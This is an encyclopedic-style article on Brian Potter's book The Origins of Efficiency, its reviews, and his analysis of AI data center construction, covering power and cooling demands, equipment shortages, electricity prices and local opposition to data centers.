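Factory-built housing fits Potter's theory least well. A factory supplies the stable process that a building site lacks, and in his learning-curve essay Potter credited much of the saving in manufactured homes to that stability. Yet Sweden's housing factories have not made houses cheap. Potter argues persuasively that a house needs too little processing for a factory to save much, but he reached this explanation after seeing prefabrication disappoint. His theory is more useful for diagnosing why a process isn't improving than for predicting how much removing an obstacle will improve it.

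In the book's conclusion, Potter hopes for what he calls flexible production. Until now, engineers have mostly mechanized work by simplifying it, so that machines had to handle little information and few surprises. Flexible automation would adapt to its surroundings, as a carpenter does. Potter told O'Shaughnessy in April 2026 that he didn't expect AI to rescue prefabrication by designing better buildings, since poor design was never the main problem. But he said robots could finally raise the industry's productivity if they could do a large share of construction work, though he thought they were still well behind chatbots.

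### Reception

In *My Book, The Origins of Efficiency, is Out Today*, Potter shared endorsements of the book from well-known writers. Derek Thompson, coauthor of *Abundance*, called him "the single best writer in America on how important things get built." Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, said he had never read another book like it, and Stewart Brand and Noah Smith also recommended it. Publishers collect such endorsements to sell books, so the reviews are a better guide to the book.

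Kling's review was warm. He had thought of time-and-motion studies, in which managers time each movement a worker makes, mainly as something modern writers condemn. He learned from Potter that the studies could also spare workers needless bending and lifting. The Dangerous Economist's *Efficiency and Creative Destruction* (2025) excerpts a review by the energy analyst Mark P. Mills, who liked the book's attention to the forgotten people who made penicillin plentiful after Fleming had become famous.

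The most critical response came from MacWright (2026), an admirer of the newsletter, who wrote in a review of *The Origins of Efficiency* that he wished he liked the book more. He enjoyed the examples but wanted more of them, and he found the theory repetitive and often obvious. He felt that each chapter switched between a story, a set of cases and a philosophy instead of building on one of them. Some repetition was probably unavoidable in a book arranged by type of improvement, because a case like the Model T involves nearly every type at once. The Ford excerpt, which follows one product from start to finish, reads more easily. MacWright also noted that much of what Stripe Press and its sister magazine publish leans toward markets and against regulation, though he called the book mostly apolitical and did not know whether the publisher had influenced it.

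The American Affairs essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also posted in May 2026, is admiring. But the reviewer thinks Potter's history should worry anyone who expects American manufacturing to revive within a few years. The country had decades of production experience when it armed for the Second World War, and has since lost much of it. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can't make a plant in Arizona run as it would in Taiwan just by installing the same equipment. The reviewer is more hopeful about housing, and suggests that the Army could use its 3D-printed barracks to develop flexible production, since barracks can all be alike. He imagines that someone who learned to build quickly in desirable places could cut the cost of housing severalfold. Automation alone could not do that, because builders would still have to pay for materials, which make up about half the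 construction cost.

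## How he came to write about AI data centers

In 2022, Potter talked about AI as a tool for builders. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that October, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether computer vision and robotics would finally raise construction productivity. Potter expected robots to begin with narrow tasks and gradually take on more. His example was a small wheeled device, much like a robot vacuum cleaner, that draws wall positions on a concrete slab. This is useful because crews often put walls in the wrong place and have to move them later.

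He thought machines would do better if engineers redesigned buildings to suit them instead of making them copy a carpenter's movements, just as a cart is far easier to build than a pair of mechanical legs. He was less hopeful about 3D-printed houses because the printers made only the walls, which were perhaps 7 or 8 percent of a building's value and which a few workers could put up quickly by hand. He has continued to follow robotics, and a weekly reading list from June 2025 in Construction Physics (2025) covered Figure's new humanoid robot and what it would take to create the training data for a general-purpose robot model.

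By 2024 he was also writing about the buildings that computing needs. In May he published *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*, about the factories that make advanced chips. Daniel Nenni reposted it on the chip industry forum SemiWiki. *How to Build an AI Data Center* followed a few weeks later and was also about how software depends on a great deal of physical equipment. Potter calculated that an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to do the computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. OpenAI trained it in a data center, a building that houses computers with the power and cooling equipment they need.

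### The Compute in America series

The essay opened a series from the Institute for Progress, Potter's think tank. The series overview, *Compute in America* (2024), set three goals: to build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, to develop new energy technologies to power it, and to speed up work on protecting AI companies' intellectual property from theft. Potter explained the engineering, and Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two parts, including the policy proposals.

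In their first paper for the Institute for Progress, Fist and Datta argued that staying at the forefront of AI would probably require clusters of chips drawing five gigawatts within five years, fifty times as much as one of the large data centers Potter described. Because chip shortages affected every country, Fist and Datta saw power as the main technological barrier specific to building in the United States. Permits for new transmission lines and connections to the grid could take ten years, so they favored generating power on site, first with gas turbines and later with small nuclear reactors and geothermal plants.

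Potter briefly made his own case for American leadership in AI. He wrote that advanced AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth, and that losing the lead would seriously weaken national security. He wanted the country to use its strength in clean firm power, meaning electricity available at any hour in any weather, to keep the data centers at home. He gave little argument for the national security claim, but the engineering in the essay doesn't depend on it.

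Wanting the United States to lead in AI doesn't imply a view on whether the technology is safe. Fist and Datta wrote about misuse and stolen models, but Potter has no known public statement on the risks of advanced AI. A reader brought his essay to the AI safety community in a post on the forum LessWrong, *How to build a data center by Construction Physics* (2024), and stressed that the work was someone else's.

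### Power and heat

Data centers used to be small. Potter wrote in the essay that Google's first was 30 servers in a 28-square-foot cage. Even in the mid-2010s, nearly all data centers drew less than 10 megawatts, but by 2024 a large one drew 100 megawatts or more, about as much as 75,000 homes. Some companies were planning campuses where several data centers would together draw close to a gigawatt. Amazon had bought a campus with 48 megawatts in place and room to expand to 960.

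Much of the growth came from packing more power into each rack, the tall frame that holds several dozen computers. Potter gave these figures:

| Type of rack | Power per rack |
|---|---|
| Early 2000s | about 1 kilowatt |
| Ordinary company data center, 2024 | 10 kilowatts or less |
| Largest internet and cloud companies, 2024 | 20 kilowatts or more |
| Nvidia system with 32 H100 AI chips | over 40 kilowatts |
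| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 120 kilowatts |

All this power turns into heat, and nearly all data centers removed it by blowing cold air through the racks. Removing one kilowatt of heat takes at least 120 cubic feet of air a minute, so a GB200 rack would need 14,400. Potter put the practical limit of air cooling at 20 to 30 kilowatts a rack, or perhaps 50 with heat exchangers at the back. Builders could spread the computers out, but according to one design guide, the air corridors might then leave only 10 percent of the floor for equipment. Potter expected a shift to liquid cooling, which pipes fluid directly to the chips. Meta had already canceled several data center projects to redesign them for AI.

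Getting enough electricity to the site was harder. Potter quoted an energy consultant who said data centers took one to two years to build, while energy availability was "three years to none." Utilities invest in lines and substations that will outlast many data centers, and they don't want to be left paying for them if a customer leaves. In Ohio, one power company proposed charging data centers for 90 percent of the electricity they requested, whether they used it or not.

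The demand is also nearly constant. The highest reliability grade for data centers allows only about 26 minutes of downtime a year, and an outage can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. A solar plant can't supply a data center by itself. This is why Potter thought the AI buildout depended on firm power and wrote that available power was "fast becoming the binding constraint on data center construction."

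### Would efficiency offset the demand?

People had predicted runaway data center demand before and been wrong. American data centers doubled their energy use between 2000 and 2007, but it then stayed flat for ten years while worldwide internet traffic grew more than twentyfold. Skeptics expected efficiency gains to hold down energy use again, citing Nvidia's new chips, AI models that needed less computation, and possible future chips that would use light or superconductors.

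Potter's reply rested partly on power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total power use divided by the power its computing equipment uses. The minimum is 1.0. In 2007 large data centers averaged about 2.5, so 100 megawatts of computing needed 250 megawatts in total, with the other 150 going to cooling, backup equipment and the like. At Google's 2024 figure of 1.1, the same computing needs 110 megawatts, which saves 140. Reaching the minimum of 1.0 would save only 10 more.

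The average in 2024 was still a little over 1.5, so many older sites had plenty of room to improve. But Google and Meta, which were building on a huge scale, had already made nearly all of these savings. Further gains had to come from the computers themselves, and Potter doubted they would be large enough. He thought Nvidia's claim of a 25-fold improvement was marketing, that many forecasts already allowed for better chips, and that more exotic designs would not arrive for years.

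He also pointed out that the computation used by the most advanced AI models was growing four to seven times a year, while internet traffic had taken about ten years to grow by a factor of 20, or roughly 35 percent a year. Between 1970 and 2020, the computation possible with a given amount of energy doubled about every 18 months, or 59 percent a year. Improvement at that rate could more than offset 35 percent growth, but if computation quadrupled every year, power use would still multiply by about two and a half each year.

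That arithmetic applies only to the largest models, which account for only a fraction of what data centers do, so it would greatly overstate total growth. Potter instead expected the outcome to fall between the skeptics' forecast and the most alarming ones. He cited a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that data centers would use 4.5 percent of the world's electricity by 2030, more than three times their share when he wrote.

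So far, the American figures support Potter's view over the skeptics'. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* (2025), data centers' share of the country's electricity rose from about 1.9 percent in 2018 to about 4.4 percent. Part of that increase came before the AI boom, but efficiency gains were no longer keeping consumption flat.

### Whether power became the constraint

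His claim about the binding constraint has held up less well. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that the grid power supplied to American data centers rose 25 percent in 2025 to about 64.4 gigawatts, nearly three times the 2020 level. That total includes cryptocurrency mining as well as AI. Still, an increase of about 13 gigawatts in one year suggests that the country had not run out of power. Fist and Datta had cited a forecast that American generation would grow by just 30 gigawatts by 2030, and warned that most new AI data centers might have to be built abroad. Their 30-gigawatt figure and S&P Global's 13-gigawatt increase may not measure power in the same way.

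Companies evidently wanted to build data centers faster than they could. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites an estimate from the analytics firm Currence that perhaps half the data centers due to open in 2026 would be late, and names trouble getting electricity as a big reason. Avanza Energy cites a similar estimate from Sightline Climate, which tracked 777 large projects announced since 2024 and thought 30 to 50 percent of those due in 2026 were unlikely to be on time. These estimates partly reflect optimistic announcements. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, found that developers were actively working on only a third of the 241 gigawatts of projects they had disclosed.

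Long waits for the equipment that data centers and power companies need are better evidence of a shortage. Before the boom, a large transformer, which raises or lowers the voltage of electricity, took 24 to 30 months to arrive. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* puts the wait for the biggest at three to five years. A developer who can finish the building in two years may therefore have to order the transformer before breaking ground. Potter was still following the transformer shortage in an April 2026 reading list for Construction Physics.

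Gas turbines were scarce as well. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions*, manufacturers were supplying the United States with about 10 gigawatts of turbines a year, while 14 large utilities had committed 64 gigawatts of capacity. At that rate, supplying it all with gas turbines would take more than six years, though utilities also have other sources. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* reports 110 gigawatts of turbine orders worldwide at the end of 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. That backlog is less than two years' output, which is a long wait for a data center developer but hardly a permanent limit.

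By May 2026, turbine makers had raised production, and Barron's reported in *How a Shortage of Electricians Could Derail the AI Boom* (2026) that the most pressing need was now for contractors with electrical expertise. One power company's chief executive complained that turbines are little use without construction crews. The shortage is partly the old problem of construction productivity. If electricians could wire twice as much in a day, the same workforce could finish far more power plants and data centers.

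### Ways around the grid

In Construction Physics' *Reading List 10/25/25* (2025), Potter described data center developers turning to old jet engines for power because the wait for new gas turbine plants was so long. The company ProEnergy rebuilds the engine cores, adds new parts and mounts each engine on a frame to generate 48 megawatts. It had sold 21 of them, just over a gigawatt in total, for two data center projects. The customers expected to rely on them for five to seven years, until the projects could connect to the grid.

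Others have offered to use less power when the grid is under strain. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, reports that data center companies and utilities both want faster connections but are still looking for common operating rules. A utility has to build enough capacity for its few busiest hours. If a data center switches to its own batteries or generators during those hours, the utility may be able to connect it before building a new plant. The computers still need power at every hour, but the grid doesn't have to provide all of it, so Potter's premise about firm power is less strict than it looked in 2024.

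The research group Epoch AI thinks the United States can meet AI's need for power. The growth in 2025 and the variety of workarounds support that view, provided companies will pay extra for electricity and accept some delay. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that developers are adopting technologies they once considered too unwieldy. Potter was right that electricity would increasingly determine where and when companies build, though difficulty getting it has slowed the boom rather than stopped it.

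### Electricity prices

In September 2025, Potter examined wholesale electricity prices, which utilities pay before adding the cost of local lines and other expenses. In *What's Happening to Wholesale Electricity Prices?* (2025), he found that these prices had been flat or falling until 2020 and had since risen faster than consumer electricity prices. In most places, a growing shortage of transmission capacity was making the cheapest power harder to reach. Readers had rightly told him that an earlier essay on solar power ignored this problem. He wasn't sure how much it would matter as batteries spread.

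Potter didn't blame data centers in his conclusion, and the blogger Andy Masley quotes it to argue that they weren't responsible, at least for the increase in household bills nationally. In *Data centers & electricity*, Masley attributes much of the increase to the jump in natural gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. He also notes that rates in Virginia, the state where data centers use the largest share of electricity, rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

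That comparison can miss much of data centers' effect on prices, because power companies trade electricity across state lines. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimates what prices would have been without data centers, using an hourly model of the American wholesale market in which 23 regions trade over limited connections. It finds that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally by 2025 and by 15 percent in northern Virginia. Trade had spread the increase to regions with few data centers, so a state without any is a poor control group. In the paper's preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3 percent by 2028.

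Masley could still be right about household bills. Wholesale power is only part of a bill, and a utility that sells more electricity can spread the fixed cost of its lines over more customers. Masley acknowledges that data centers have raised costs in some places and that the national situation could change.

### Local opposition

People object to data centers partly because of rising bills and water use. In 2025 Potter wrote that American data centers consumed about 66 million gallons of water a day, around 6 percent of what the country's golf courses used. A town with a small water supply could still have good reason to worry about a large data center. His point about concentrated harms and diffuse benefits fits data centers well, because most of the people who use an AI model live far from the building that runs it.

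In the 2024 essay, Potter mentioned that opposition and scarce power might push data centers from big metropolitan areas to smaller cities. He treated opposition as a secondary problem, but it has since become much bigger. Denning reports that more than 70 percent of Americans oppose data center construction in their area, and that opponents blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth an estimated $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) connects the local disputes to wider anxiety about how AI will affect jobs and daily life, which better electrical infrastructure won't resolve.

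Thompson (2026), in *The next data center bottleneck isn't power. It's public support*, took it as a warning to developers that even Texas had acted to slow them down. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. The measures restricted construction in various ways, so the count doesn't show how much capacity the country will lose, but even developers that generate power with their own turbines still need sites.
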